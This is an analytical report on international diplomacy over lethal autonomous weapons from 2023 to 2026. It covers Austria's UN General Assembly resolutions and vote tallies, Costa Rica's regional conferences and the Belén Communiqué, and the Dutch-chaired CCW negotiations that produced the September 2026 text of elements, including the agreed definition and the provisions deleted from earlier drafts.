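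The "Humanity at the Crossroads" conference took place in the Hofburg palace on 29 and 30 April 2024. More than 1,000 people attended, including delegates from 144 states, more than are party to the CCW. Diplomats took part in plenaries and panels with people from industry, universities and campaigning groups. Pope Francis sent a message, and the foreign ministers of Albania, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Sierra Leone spoke alongside their Austrian host, Alexander Schallenberg. Austria presented the event as building on earlier regional conferences, the first of them in Costa Rica.

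Schallenberg issued a chair's summary, which did not need every delegation's approval, rather than a negotiated final document. *Strong Support at Conference for 'Killer Robot' Regulation* (Klare, 2024) reports that Schallenberg found "strong convergence" on a two-tier approach. One tier would prohibit weapons that cannot be used lawfully or are ethically unacceptable. The summary also affirmed a "strong commitment" to work urgently for an international legal instrument. Austria sent it to the Secretary-General as a contribution to his report.

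A summary of this kind avoids the consensus rule, but it is weak evidence of what 144 governments think, because it is the host's account and none of them voted on it. The organisers acknowledged that the conference had not settled exactly how to regulate the weapons.

Participants were most clearly divided over the choice of forum. Australia, Canada, Italy, Japan, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States said the CCW remained the right place for the talks. Klare lists a larger group as favouring treaty negotiations, including Austria, Brazil, Egypt, Germany, Mexico, Pakistan, South Africa and Switzerland. He concludes that most participants seemed ready to abandon the CCW, preferably for the General Assembly. That conclusion goes too far for at least two of the states he names, since Switzerland defended the CCW in its submission to the Secretary-General and Austria's submission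 praised the GGE's work as valuable.

### Consultations in New York

Austria used the Secretary-General's report as the basis for its next resolution. In autumn 2024, with 27 co-sponsors, it asked the Assembly to arrange informal consultations on the report in New York. These were the first talks on autonomous weapons to include all states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). The First Committee approved the draft on 5 November by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions. The Assembly adopted it as resolution 79/62 on 2 December by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it, according to the United Nations.

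The abstentions listed in Human Rights Watch (2024) include China, India, Iran, Israel and Türkiye and, more surprisingly, Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states. Human Rights Watch observes that many of the abstaining states have been investing heavily in military AI. The war in Ukraine is a likely reason for caution among the last six, since autonomous weapons might help a smaller army hold off a larger one. Russia, whose interests in the war were opposed to theirs, did not support the resolution either.

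The consultations, held on 12 and 13 May 2025, were open to every government, and 96 states attended. That is about half of the UN's membership, but fewer than went to Vienna and fewer than belong to the CCW. Kmentt says the consultations gave the Dutch chair of the GGE a wider range of views than he would have heard in Geneva. According to the machine-made transcript *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (UN Transcripts, 2025), Russia's delegate dismissed them, saying that a limited number of states had merely repeated well-known positions.

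Austria also tried to reach people outside diplomacy. On the first day of the New York talks, it supported a public session at a European internet governance meeting, the second in a series that had begun in Riyadh. Digital Watch's *Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) reports that Benjamin Tallis of Helsing, a German company that makes military drones and AI, told the session that the weapons are not radically new. He argued that commanders have always delegated limited tasks to subordinates, and that delegating them to machines continues that practice. He also warned against democracies falling behind authoritarian rivals.

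At the same session, Aloisia Wörgetter, the Austrian ambassador to the Council of Europe, said that Austria had earlier wanted the Council's convention on artificial intelligence to cover defence, but the other negotiators did not agree. The General Assembly was therefore one of several places where Austria had tried to get military uses of AI onto the agenda.

### Pressing Geneva to finish, 2025 and 2026

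By autumn 2025 the GGE had a detailed draft and one year left on its mandate, and Austria adjusted its next resolution accordingly. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), resolution 80/57, calls on the CCW parties to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". It also encourages more countries to join the CCW. It only encourages states to "conduct further exchanges" and does not arrange another round of consultations in New York.

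Austria and 30 co-sponsors put the text forward. They included all eleven sponsors of the 2023 draft and small island states such as Kiribati, Tonga and Vanuatu. No leading military power sponsored it, and neither did the Netherlands, which was chairing the GGE. The First Committee adopted the text on 6 November by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, and the Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions.

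The Stop Killer Robots campaign's *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) called it "extremely disappointing" that the resolution did not reflect the majority's wish to start treaty negotiations urgently. This describes the text fairly, but asking for negotiations in New York would have given the governments that disliked the Geneva draft a reason to stop working on it.

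In September 2026 the GGE agreed on its text, as the Assembly had asked. The resolution probably deserves little of the credit, because the CCW parties had themselves told the group to finish by 2026.

The First Committee voted on autonomous weapons again in October 2026, with 163 states in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That was seven more than in the committee a year earlier and one fewer than in 2023. Support had been very high from the start, but the Review Conference in November did not agree on a treaty mandate.

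### How the largest military powers voted

Some states changed position considerably, which the totals do not show. The table gives votes in the full Assembly, except for the American and Chinese positions for 2023, which are from the First Committee. Published lists for 2024 and 2025 name only the states that opposed or abstained, so a state not named either voted in favour or did not vote.

| Resolution | For–against–abstaining | United States | Russia | China | India |
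|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | 152–4–11 | For | Against | Abstained | Against |
| 79/62 (2024) | 166–3–15 | On neither list | Against | Abstained | Abstained |
| 80/57 (2025) | 164–6–7 | Against | Against | Abstained | On neither list |

Russia has opposed all of these resolutions, and China has abstained on all of them. The United States changed its position the most, from a vote in favour in 2023 to a vote against in 2025, after a new administration took office. Belarus, Burundi, North Korea, Israel and Russia also voted against the 2025 resolution. The US objection seems to have been broader than Austria's text. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) shows that on the same day the United States voted against a separate resolution on military AI from the Netherlands and South Korea.

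India moved the other way. It opposed the first resolution, abstained on the second, and was later listed as neither opposing nor abstaining. This shift did not amount to support for a treaty, and in November 2026 the Austrian newspaper Heute, in *Diese vier Staaten blockieren Killerroboter-Verbot* (2026), named India, the United States, Russia and Israel as the four countries blocking binding rules.

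### What the votes prove

Voting for one of these resolutions does not commit a state to joining a treaty. The United States supported the first one while promoting voluntary rules instead of a treaty. These positions were consistent because the resolution asked only for a report.

Far fewer states have openly backed more demanding steps. When 156 states voted for Austria's resolution in the First Committee in November 2025, only 42 had joined Brazil's statement that they were ready to negotiate on the GGE's draft, although others may have agreed without signing. A year later, nearly 100 states backed binding negotiations, still about 60 fewer than usually vote in favour in New York.

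Separate votes on single paragraphs give a better idea of what governments would accept. Any state can ask for one, and in 2025 the United States, Iran and Russia asked for votes on Austria's text. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) gives the results in the full Assembly:

- No state opposed the paragraph affirming that international law, including IHL and human rights law, applies to autonomous weapons. The vote was 147 to 0, with 9 abstentions.
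- The paragraph noting the Secretary-General's calls for treaty negotiations passed by 140 to 3, with 14 abstentions.
- The call to complete the GGE's text with a view to future negotiations passed by 138 to 5, with 14 abstentions.
- Four states voted against putting the subject on the next year's agenda.

Support for the call on the GGE was 26 votes lower than for the resolution as a whole, mostly because 20 fewer delegations voted on the paragraph. The number opposing or abstaining rose only from 13 to 19, so open resistance was limited to a small group even on the most demanding sentence in the text. But that sentence mentions only "future negotiations", not whether they should produce a treaty.

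Support can also lapse. Argentina was one of the 23 states behind the Swiss submission of 2022, which committed them to work towards prohibitions, but in 2025 it abstained on a much milder text.

The General Assembly votes are more useful as a record of who objects. In the CCW, a government that dislikes a proposal can often let another state object, but in the General Assembly it has to cast its own vote in public. By late 2025, a year before the Review Conference, the American votes had shown that the US position had hardened.

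### The dispute over using two forums

Opponents of the Austrian approach say that a second forum weakens the first. Supporters of a treaty have less reason to compromise in Geneva if they can get what they want in New York, and governments with small delegations have to cover two sets of meetings. The greater danger is that the main military powers lose interest in the CCW because other states are only waiting there until they can negotiate elsewhere, which could lead to a treaty without any of the countries that make the weapons.

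Some of the objections are more practical. In November 2025, Russia explained its vote on the separate military AI resolution by saying that states could exchange views in the existing UN Disarmament Commission at no additional cost. Belarus wanted to keep such questions in established bodies, including the GGE. Both governments also opposed Austria's resolutions, so they may favour the CCW partly because they can block decisions there. That explanation fits Canada and Japan less well, though they also preferred the CCW.

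Austria replies that the two forums do different jobs. The CCW works out how the law of war applies to the weapons, with the main military powers present, while the Assembly hears from everyone else and covers the subjects that the CCW omits. Kmentt presented the resolutions as support for the GGE, and told governments in April 2026 that he hoped the group's text would become the basis for negotiations.

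So far, the resolutions have not done the predicted damage to the CCW talks, which favours Austria on that narrow point. In November 2023, the month the First Committee voted on the first resolution, the CCW parties gave the GGE its strongest mandate yet. Russia and the United States stayed in the talks and accepted the text of September 2026. Nothing shows, however, that the resolutions caused this progress.

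However, Austria held back the process in New York. It kept its resolutions mild so that they would not compete with the talks in Geneva, and in 2025 it let the consultations lapse. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on AI risks, had told the Vienna conference that the CCW was "a dead end" and that the Assembly should negotiate the treaty. Austria did not ask the Assembly to do that between 2023 and 2025. The possibility of a later request probably put some pressure on the states blocking a treaty, but they had already seen three resolutions pass without one.

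In June 2026 Austria won a seat on the UN Security Council for 2027 and 2028 (UN News, 2026), which will give it another place to raise autonomous weapons. Kmentt had said before the vote that disarmament would shape Austria's work on the Council if it won. Its term will coincide with the GGE's two further years of drafting. As a member, Austria can raise escalation and the spread of autonomous weapons to armed groups, but the United States, Russia and China can each veto anything it proposes.

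## Costa Rica: building regional support outside the Geneva talks

On 23 and 24 February 2023, Costa Rica hosted the first regional intergovernmental conference on autonomous weapons in Belén, a town near San José. Governments from across Latin America and the Caribbean attended and together called for a treaty, ten months before the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject.

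Costa Rica had started inside the CCW, where it helped to write a complete draft treaty.

### The draft protocol of 2022

By late 2021 Costa Rica belonged to an informal group of ten that wanted a sixth CCW protocol. According to Human Rights Watch (2021), the other members were Argentina, Ecuador, El Salvador, Panama, Peru, Uruguay, the State of Palestine, the Philippines and Sierra Leone. In 2022 Costa Rica co-sponsored the United Nations' *Roadmap Towards a New Protocol on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) and then the draft protocol.

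The United Nations' *Draft Protocol VI* (2022) names eleven sponsors, seven of them Latin American. The other four are Kazakhstan, Nigeria, the Philippines and Sierra Leone. A press release from the Philippine Mission to the UN in Geneva lists Costa Rica among the countries that drafted the text. No lead author is named, so Costa Rica is best described as one of several drafters.

The draft covered the development, production, possession, transfer and use of prohibited weapons. It defined meaningful human control as enough human judgement and intervention to keep people responsible for the use of force, including the ability to supervise a weapon and abort its operation. States would have had to register and track their autonomous weapons, avoid training data that could entrench racial or gender bias, and report every year on their compliance. They would also have had to be transparent about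 "all aspects" of development, which governments with secret weapons programmes were unlikely to accept.

The main prohibition was badly drafted. It applied only if a weapon's autonomous functions were designed for attacks outside meaningful human control *and* its use did not comply with IHL principles or the dictates of public conscience. Under a literal reading, the ban would not cover a weapon without any human control if its use complied with those standards. The draft also had no separate ban on antipersonnel autonomous weapons, although the group of ten had wanted one in 2021.

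The sponsors submitted a revised draft in May 2023, which they described in their joint contribution to the UN Secretary-General's 2024 report. It prohibited weapons that cannot be used with meaningful human control, including those whose operation people cannot predict, explain or trace. It also had a separate section of regulations, which drew on draft articles proposed by a US-led group. Chile, Colombia and the Dominican Republic later joined the sponsors, bringing their number to sixteen. But the CCW parties never agreed to negotiate on this draft, and from 2024 the GGE worked on the Dutch chair's text instead.

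### Who went to Belén

Costa Rica organised the conference with the Foundation for Peace and Democracy (FUNPADEM), a local non-governmental organisation. FUNPADEM and the ministries of foreign affairs, public security and science had already launched a national campaign "for a country free of autonomous weapons" in 2021, according to Project Ploughshares' *Regional Conference on the Social and Humanitarian Impact of Autonomous Weapons*. The organisers hoped the conference would revive the international debate and help the negotiations in the CCW and elsewhere.

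Nearly every government in the region sent representatives to the meeting, according to Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*. Officials from thirteen other countries attended as observers: Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Ireland, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Russia, Switzerland and the United States. The ICRC's president and the UN's disarmament chief also spoke.

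Campaigners also had an unusually large part in the government conference. Stop Killer Robots held its own global meeting in San José from 20 to 22 February, with 68 campaigners from 29 countries. Human Rights Watch's *Digital Dehumanization Paves Way for Killer Robots* reports that Costa Rica's vice minister for multilateral affairs, Christian Guillermet-Fernández, told the meeting's closing session, "We cannot wait any longer". Jacqulyn Kantack, a Harvard law student who took part, writes that Costa Rica made sure non-governmental organisations could give statements and sit on panels at the government conference.

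### What the communiqué commits states to

The conference adopted the Belén Communiqué. Article 36's *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* (2023) and The Tico Times' *Latin America warns of the urgent need for autonomous weapons legislation* both give the number of participating states as 33, which would be every independent country in the region. Just Security says "over 30". The text the UN published does not list signatories, so the exact figure is uncertain.

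In the communiqué, the delegates recognise the need for a legally binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations that guarantee meaningful human control. They then "acknowledge the need for further actions" of four kinds:

- to work together to promote the urgent negotiation of such an instrument;
- to take an active part in advancing common positions towards those negotiations;
- to cooperate with international organisations, campaigners and academics;
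- to keep talking among themselves about recommendations they could promote in the CCW and "other multilateral forums".

The communiqué is a fairly soft political commitment to promote negotiations. It sets no deadline and does not specify which weapons a treaty should prohibit or where states should negotiate it. Mexico and Trinidad and Tobago welcomed action in several venues, notably the General Assembly or the Human Rights Council, but the agreed text also keeps the CCW as an option. Leaving the forum open let governments that still hoped for a sixth CCW protocol endorse the same document as those that had lost patience with the Geneva talks.

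### Why hold a regional meeting

Russia and the United States were only observers in Belén, so the governments of the region could adopt a text without their consent.

A regional meeting can also include states that have no vote in the CCW. Article 36 considered this one of the main gains from the Belén meeting, because several Caribbean countries do not belong to the convention. It also thought the meeting made political work outside the CCW seem normal. After seeing a declaration adopted there, governments could more easily imagine negotiating a treaty outside the CCW.

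The third advantage is that governments leave with agreed wording to reuse. Within a month, on 25 March 2023, the heads of state and government of the Ibero-American countries, which include Spain and Portugal, issued the Ibero-American Summit's *Comunicado especial sobre el impacto social y humanitario de las armas autónomas* (2023). Officials had agreed on the Belén text, and the leaders copied most of it almost word for word, adding a reference to the responsibility of non-state armed groups. They weakened it slightly by dropping the word "urgent" from the call for negotiations.

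The Belén conference probably persuaded few governments to support a treaty. Many in the region already did, and some had joined the statement by 70 states at the General Assembly in October 2022. The Non-Aligned Movement, which has well over a hundred members, had also called for a treaty. The conference mainly combined separate national positions into a single text.

### Port of Spain, Manila and Freetown

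Luxembourg held a conference in April 2023, and meetings in Trinidad and Tobago, the Philippines and Sierra Leone followed. The Philippines and Sierra Leone had sponsored the draft protocol with Costa Rica, so the idea spread partly through an existing alliance. Stop Killer Robots helped to organise the Caribbean meeting, where Maritza Chan-Valverde, Costa Rica's ambassador to the UN, was one of the opening speakers.

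The security agency of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) hosted that meeting in Port of Spain on 5 and 6 September 2023. Participants paid particular attention to gangs, border security and policing, and CARICOM argued that global discussion had concentrated on war and neglected such domestic risks. Its declaration was more specific than the Belén text. As Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference* quotes it, states committed to working towards a treaty prohibiting weapons "designed or employed to apply force against persons", a prohibition close to the one the ICRC recommends. They also encouraged work in the General Assembly.

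Caribbean governments still took an interest in the Geneva talks. CARICOM held a separate workshop on bringing more countries into the CCW, according to Caribbean Times' *CARIBBEAN-Region urged to be fully prepared to deal with lethal autonomous weapons*.

The Philippines hosted 24 Indo-Pacific states and five observers near Manila on 13 and 14 December 2023. The Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs' *Philippines Calls for Indo-Pacific Voices to Address Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Risks* (2023) reports that the participants discussed the draft protocol among other options, and that the vice president of Palau raised the issue of possible damage to the marine environment. The meeting produced no joint declaration because the organisers had planned only a summary report. The Philippines later presented the concerns raised at the meeting to delegates in Geneva.

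Representatives of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) met in Freetown on 17 and 18 April 2024, less than two weeks before the Vienna conference. Their *Communiqué of the Regional Conference on the Peace and Security Aspects* (2024) cites the Belén and CARICOM texts. They worried that autonomous weapons would become easy to copy and would reach terrorists and criminal networks in a region where weak arms controls had already made conflicts worse.

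| Meeting | Call for a treaty | Weapons to prohibit | Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belén, February 2023 | Delegates acknowledge the need to promote "urgent negotiation" | Not specified | Mentions the CCW and other forums |
| Port of Spain, September 2023 | States will "collaborate on endeavours aimed at negotiating" one | Unpredictable or uncontrollable weapons that can use force without meaningful human control; weapons designed or used against people | Encourages work in the General Assembly and other inclusive forums |
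| Manila, December 2023 | No joint declaration | None agreed | None agreed |
| Freetown, April 2024 | Representatives commit "to support the urgent negotiation" of one | Not specified | Not specified |

The Freetown commitment is the most direct of the three because the representatives promised to support negotiations rather than only acknowledging a need. Only the Caribbean states agreed on banning weapons that target people. The regions therefore all demanded a treaty but did not fully agree on what it should contain.

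### Did the shared position reach the UN?

Stop Killer Robots (2025) called the regional initiatives "essential in building momentum", but the campaign helped to organise some of the meetings, so it is not a neutral judge of them. The number of states supporting a treaty rose from 86 at the time of the Belén conference, according to Kantack, to more than 120 by May 2025, according to the campaign. Part of the increase may come from the regional declarations, since every government that endorsed one can be counted as a supporter.

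Some of the regional support carried over to the UN General Assembly in New York. Trinidad and Tobago was among the 16 states that submitted the 2024 draft resolution there, a year after it hosted the Caribbean conference.

Regional support was weaker in Geneva. The United Nations' *Working paper* (2025) shows that 42 states backed negotiations on the Dutch chair's text in November 2025. They included 14 of the 16 states behind the draft protocol but only 12 of the 33 countries credited with the Belén Communiqué, and none of those 12 belongs to CARICOM. Many Caribbean countries are outside the convention, which explains part of the gap but not all of it, since states outside the convention could associate themselves with the paper as observers, as Kiribati and Thailand did. Some governments may also have withheld support because they wanted a stronger text or a different forum.

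The 42 states accepted "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as a key principle, whereas the Belén text had referred to meaningful human control. Costa Rica and its allies evidently valued a chance of negotiations more than their preferred wording.

Argentina's support was weakening in 2024, a few months after a change of government, and had lapsed by the 2025 vote in New York. In its 2024 submission to the Secretary-General, Argentina still described itself as part of the draft protocol group. But it argued that no measure should limit a state's right to develop, acquire or use autonomous technologies, and it recommended codes of conduct and other non-binding tools alongside any treaty. Argentina and Uruguay were not among the 14 states listed on the group's own joint submission in May 2024.

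### The value of having no army

Costa Rica's officials often mention that it has no army. Its 2024 submission begins, "As a neutral country and unarmed democracy", and the announcement of the Belén conference described the country in almost the same terms.

Other participants at Belén gave different reasons for respecting their hosts. The Philippine representative praised Costa Rica's leadership and spoke of a common heritage and a shared commitment to human dignity, without mentioning that the country has no army (Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs, *Costa Rica Regional Conference on the Social and Humanitarian Impact*). In *ICRC president statement to the Regional Conference*, Spoljaric Egger (2023) credited the region's governments with their work on earlier treaties, including those on nuclear weapons and the arms trade, and recalled that they had helped stop weaker CCW standards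 from undermining the ban on cluster munitions. The West African representatives cited the Belén text rather than the character of the host country.

These few statements give no evidence that Costa Rica's lack of an army persuaded anyone, though diplomats may take such a well-known fact for granted. Having no army probably helps in a more limited way, because nobody can suspect Costa Rica of trying to restrict a rival's weapons while keeping its own. But it also means Costa Rica has no weapons to give up in return for another state's restraint.

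Costa Rica's argument about crime may have been more persuasive to its neighbours. In 2024 it warned that traffickers could use autonomous weapons to protect drug shipments, control territory and attack police. Costa Rica has no army but still has to deal with armed gangs, as do Caribbean and West African states. Both regional declarations warned of the same danger.

### Costa Rica after 2023

Costa Rica kept its position after the Belén conference but became less prominent in the campaign for a treaty. It sponsored the first General Assembly resolution and those of 2024 and 2025. In Geneva, it supported the November 2025 paper but did not join Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland in submitting it. It was not among the five most active speakers at the GGE's March 2026 session, or in the core group of seven that led the push for a binding protocol that November.

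Costa Rica has not retreated from its position in public. In October 2025 its ambassador warned in *First Committee General Debate* that time was running out to adopt a binding instrument (Chan-Valverde, 2025). Six months later another Costa Rican diplomat said in *Disarmament Commission*, a statement to the UN body of that name, that no autonomous system should select or attack targets without "effective and verifiable human control" (Pizarro Campos, 2026). Requiring the control to be verifiable goes further than the Belén text, which did not address how one state could check another's compliance.

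Neither diplomat explained why others had taken the lead, so any explanation is tentative. Costa Rica may have been busy with other disarmament work. Chan-Valverde was chairing the First Committee when she spoke at the opening of the New York consultations in May 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), and a chair has less freedom to campaign. In November 2025 Costa Rica was due to host an international conference on explosive weapons in populated areas, days after the CCW parties met in Geneva. Both jobs took up diplomats' time, but that does not prove they displaced work on autonomous weapons. Costa Ricans also elected a new president, Laura Fernández, in February 2026, though the April speech shows no change of policy.

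Another possibility is that Costa Rica no longer needed to lead. Three of the seven states in the November 2026 core group, Brazil, Mexico and Panama, are Latin American. Panama, which also has no army, had worked with Costa Rica on the draft protocol since 2021.

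## The Netherlands and Switzerland in the chair: the 2026 text and the mandate that followed

Austria and Costa Rica could campaign openly for a treaty, but the diplomats who chaired the talks had to find wording that Russia and the United States would not block. Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the GGE from 2024 to 2026 while it wrote its text of elements, and Julien Thöni of Switzerland presided over the Review Conference that decided what to do with it. Both got an agreement, but each agreement was weaker than the draft delegations had started from.

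### What a chair can do when any party can object

Most of a chair's power comes from drafting, since a chair cannot outvote or overrule anyone. Delegations submit proposals, but the chair decides which ones go into the next draft, and delegations then have to debate that draft. In den Bosch wrote the GGE's final report, including its text of elements. According to a United Nations transcript, he told delegates beforehand that he would prepare the report "following the usual structure".

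The chair also decides what delegations discuss and in what order. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* describes the chair's plan for the March 2026 session. He would skip the general debate, take comments on each part of the text, and then ask delegations to work out compromises where they differed. He also urged them not to suggest new ideas. A general debate lets every government repeat whether it wants a treaty, a question the group had no chance of settling.

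A delegation that has publicly called a paragraph unacceptable may privately tell the chair which small change in wording would make it acceptable. The chair can then propose that change as his own, so that nobody has to give way in front of allies. He also has to judge when to present a text. If he presents it too early, delegations commit themselves to objections they might have dropped, and if he waits too long, he runs out of meeting days.

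These methods work on governments that want some kind of result. They do little to a government that would be content with none.

### Earlier chairs and the guiding principles of 2019

Amandeep Singh Gill of India chaired the GGE in its first two years, and in 2018 it drew up ten possible guiding principles. Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, a country of about two million people, took over in 2019. Under him the group added an eleventh principle, on how people and machines interact, and the CCW parties endorsed the whole set that November. In shortened form, the principles are:

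1. IHL applies fully to all weapons systems, including autonomous ones.
2. Humans remain responsible for decisions to use them.
3. Interaction between humans and machines should ensure that use complies with international law. It may take various forms at different stages of a weapon's life.
4. States should ensure accountability, including through a responsible chain of command.
5. States must determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon when they study, develop or acquire it.
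6. States should consider safeguards against hacking, theft and acquisition by terrorists.
7. Risk assessment belongs in the design, testing and deployment of the technology.
8. States should consider how the technology could help people to comply with IHL.
9. Policy should not treat the technology as if it were human.
10. Policy should not hamper peaceful uses.
11. The CCW is an appropriate forum, and seeks a balance between military necessity and humanitarian concerns.

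Several of these restate existing law, and none prohibits a weapon. The third comes closest to a rule on human control but does not specify how much control a person must have. Still, they were the first substantive text on autonomous weapons that every CCW party had accepted. The chain of command, legal reviews and accountability all reappeared in the Dutch chair's drafts.

The next two chairs also came from small states but achieved less. Jānis Kārkliņš of Latvia, who chaired in 2020 when the pandemic disrupted the meetings, compiled the points that governments' comments on the principles had in common. Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve of Belgium tried in 2021 to turn these points into recommendations, but the group could not agree on any. The Sixth Review Conference then gave the group ten more days of meetings in 2022, which Stop Killer Robots' *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots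 fails* called "shockingly short" of what the world needed.

Brazil's Flávio Damico chaired the group after that. Stop Killer Robots' *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* (2023) dismissed the report that states adopted under him in May 2023 as "hollow on the content". That judgement now looks too harsh. When in den Bosch defended one of his own paragraphs three years later, he pointed out that it followed the language of the 2023 report, which no party could easily disown.

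### How the Dutch chair built the text

In den Bosch had more time than his predecessors. *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, by the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands to the Conference on Disarmament, notes that the November 2023 mandate was the group's first to run for three years. The parties had asked the group to finish by the end of 2025 if it could, but it needed the third year. In a United Nations transcript of September 2026, In den Bosch says that the group met formally for 30 days, ten each year, and that he held numerous informal consultations in between.

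Governments had brought their own detailed proposals. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists Pakistan's elements of a legal instrument alongside draft articles from a group that included Australia, Canada, Estonia and Japan. Neither side was likely to work from the other's paper. The chair, in den Bosch, put forward a text in August 2024 that combined proposals from different states, so governments could amend it without accepting a rival's draft.

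He revised it often, sometimes overnight. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* shows new versions of several sections on 5 and 6 March 2025 and a full update in May. It also shows two rewrites, on 3 and 4 September, of the opening section, which covers what counts as an autonomous weapon.

Stop Killer Robots noted that no state was obliged to adopt whatever text emerged. The December 2025 draft also carried the GGE on LAWS's condition that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". That condition made it easy for governments to accept a paragraph provisionally, since they could still withdraw their agreement, but it also allowed a delegation to wait until the last week to reopen a paragraph that had stood for years.

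### The final week, 31 August to 4 September 2026

In den Bosch opened the last session by reminding delegates that their task was to agree on a set of elements, "Nothing less, but also nothing more". According to the United Nations (2026) transcript, he added that the responsibility to deliver lay with them.

Several governments then asked for deletions. In *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21 focused on the arguments over two provisions.

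One paragraph prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". Israel wanted to keep only the part about limiting effects. It argued that the law requires a reasonable effort to assess expected harm from the information available before an attack, but does not require the weapon's effects to be foreseen before it can be used. The United States considered the paragraph redundant because another one already required lawful use. Austria replied that the wording had long been in the text without objection from any delegation and fully reflected existing law.

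The other provision required states to be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain how a weapon operates. Russia, India and Israel objected that terms such as "explainability" were unclear. A representative of the University of Nottingham replied that the terms were already in use in AI and robotics, and defined traceability, for example, as recording and preserving a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour so that someone could reconstruct them. Turkey said that absolute predictability was an unrealistic standard for systems that learn, and Pakistan responded that nobody was asking for it.

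Panama backed Spain and others in refusing so many deletions at such a late stage. But the consensus rule favors a government that wants a paragraph removed over one that wants to keep it, because if neither gives way there is no text at all, which hurts the text's supporters most.

In den Bosch circulated a revised draft on Thursday 3 September. The United Nations transcript of that day shows that he tried to protect it by asking for only a few general comments and moving the paragraphs on human control to an informal evening meeting. He also asked delegations to leave the definition alone while he was still working on it. For one disputed paragraph, he borrowed wording from the CCW's preamble, which every party had already accepted by joining. Australia, South Korea, Japan, France, Canada and Brazil said they supported the draft or could accept it with little change.

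The following evening he "stopped the clock", the diplomatic practice of continuing past a deadline as if it had not arrived. The session finished in the early hours of Saturday 5 September, though the report is officially dated the 4th. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced an agreement by 128 countries, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). More precisely, none of the 128 parties had objected. By Friday morning, Automated Decision Research had counted 53 states speaking for themselves in that week's formal meetings.

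### The agreed definition

Delegates call the opening paragraph a "characterization", since a definition might suggest that they were already writing a treaty. EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, reproduces it. A lethal autonomous weapon system has to meet four conditions:

- it combines one or more weapons with technological components "operating together";
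- it is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target";
- it can do so in a way that "results in loss of life";
- it does this without intervention by a human operating the system.

The word "capable" matters most. In den Bosch put on record, according to a United Nations transcript, that it governs everything after it, and that the group had considered and not adopted proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. On the chair's reading, a system designed to shoot down drones falls within the definition if it could also pick out and destroy a crewed helicopter by itself. A government therefore cannot take a weapon out of the definition by calling it defensive.

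He also explained that a weapon is still autonomous if a commander sets only a class of target and the weapon selects which objects to attack within it. The Harpy, which searches for any radar of the right type, would count as autonomous. A weapon seems not to count if the people planning the attack have themselves identified a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks. This line may be hard to draw in practice, since a formation can split up or mix with civilian traffic after the launch.

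Sari also sees a problem with the first condition. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which covered parts a weapon needs to work, such as a launcher, but not a weather station that supplies useful data. In den Bosch said the new phrase meant the same thing, but Sari doubts it. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and a third system may fire, and the combination can change from one attack to the next. Read literally, the definition could cover a sensor simply because it can contribute to an attack, and states might then have to include it in their weapon reviews.

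### What the final text lost

Nearly all the changes since the earlier drafts went in one direction. The table below compares the final text with the December 2025 draft, except for the predictability requirement, which appeared in the June 2026 version. For the final text, the table relies on Hankyoreh 21's comparison and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

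| Subject | Earlier draft | Text agreed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Effects that users cannot anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | Paragraph deleted |
| Making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that nobody can use lawfully | States to refrain | Paragraph deleted |
| Human role | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Law that the human role should uphold | International law, in particular IHL | IHL only |
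| A system changing its own mission | Not without human intervention | Deleted |
| Major modifications to a weapon | New review for compliance with IHL | Deleted |
| Number of attacks a weapon may make by itself | Limited | Deleted |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Required | Deleted |
| Ethical considerations | Due regard | Deleted |
| Design and development | Rules to be taken into account | References deleted |

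The first deletion, probably the most serious, removed the prohibition closest to Switzerland's own wording. In August the ICRC (2026) had asked states to keep both that paragraph and the one on predictability, because the two applied the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks to autonomous weapons. Both paragraphs were deleted, but the ban still binds states, so their removal does not make any attack lawful. However, Israel's argument revealed a disagreement about what a commander has to foresee, and the agreed text no longer settles it.

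Delegates fought over the reversed order of "control" and "judgement". Pakistan had explained in 2025 that judgement means answering questions such as whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. Control means being able to act on the answers, for instance by stopping an attack or changing its target. Portugal, Pakistan and others feared that in the phrase "control and human judgement" the word "human" no longer applied to control, so a government could claim that software was exercising it.

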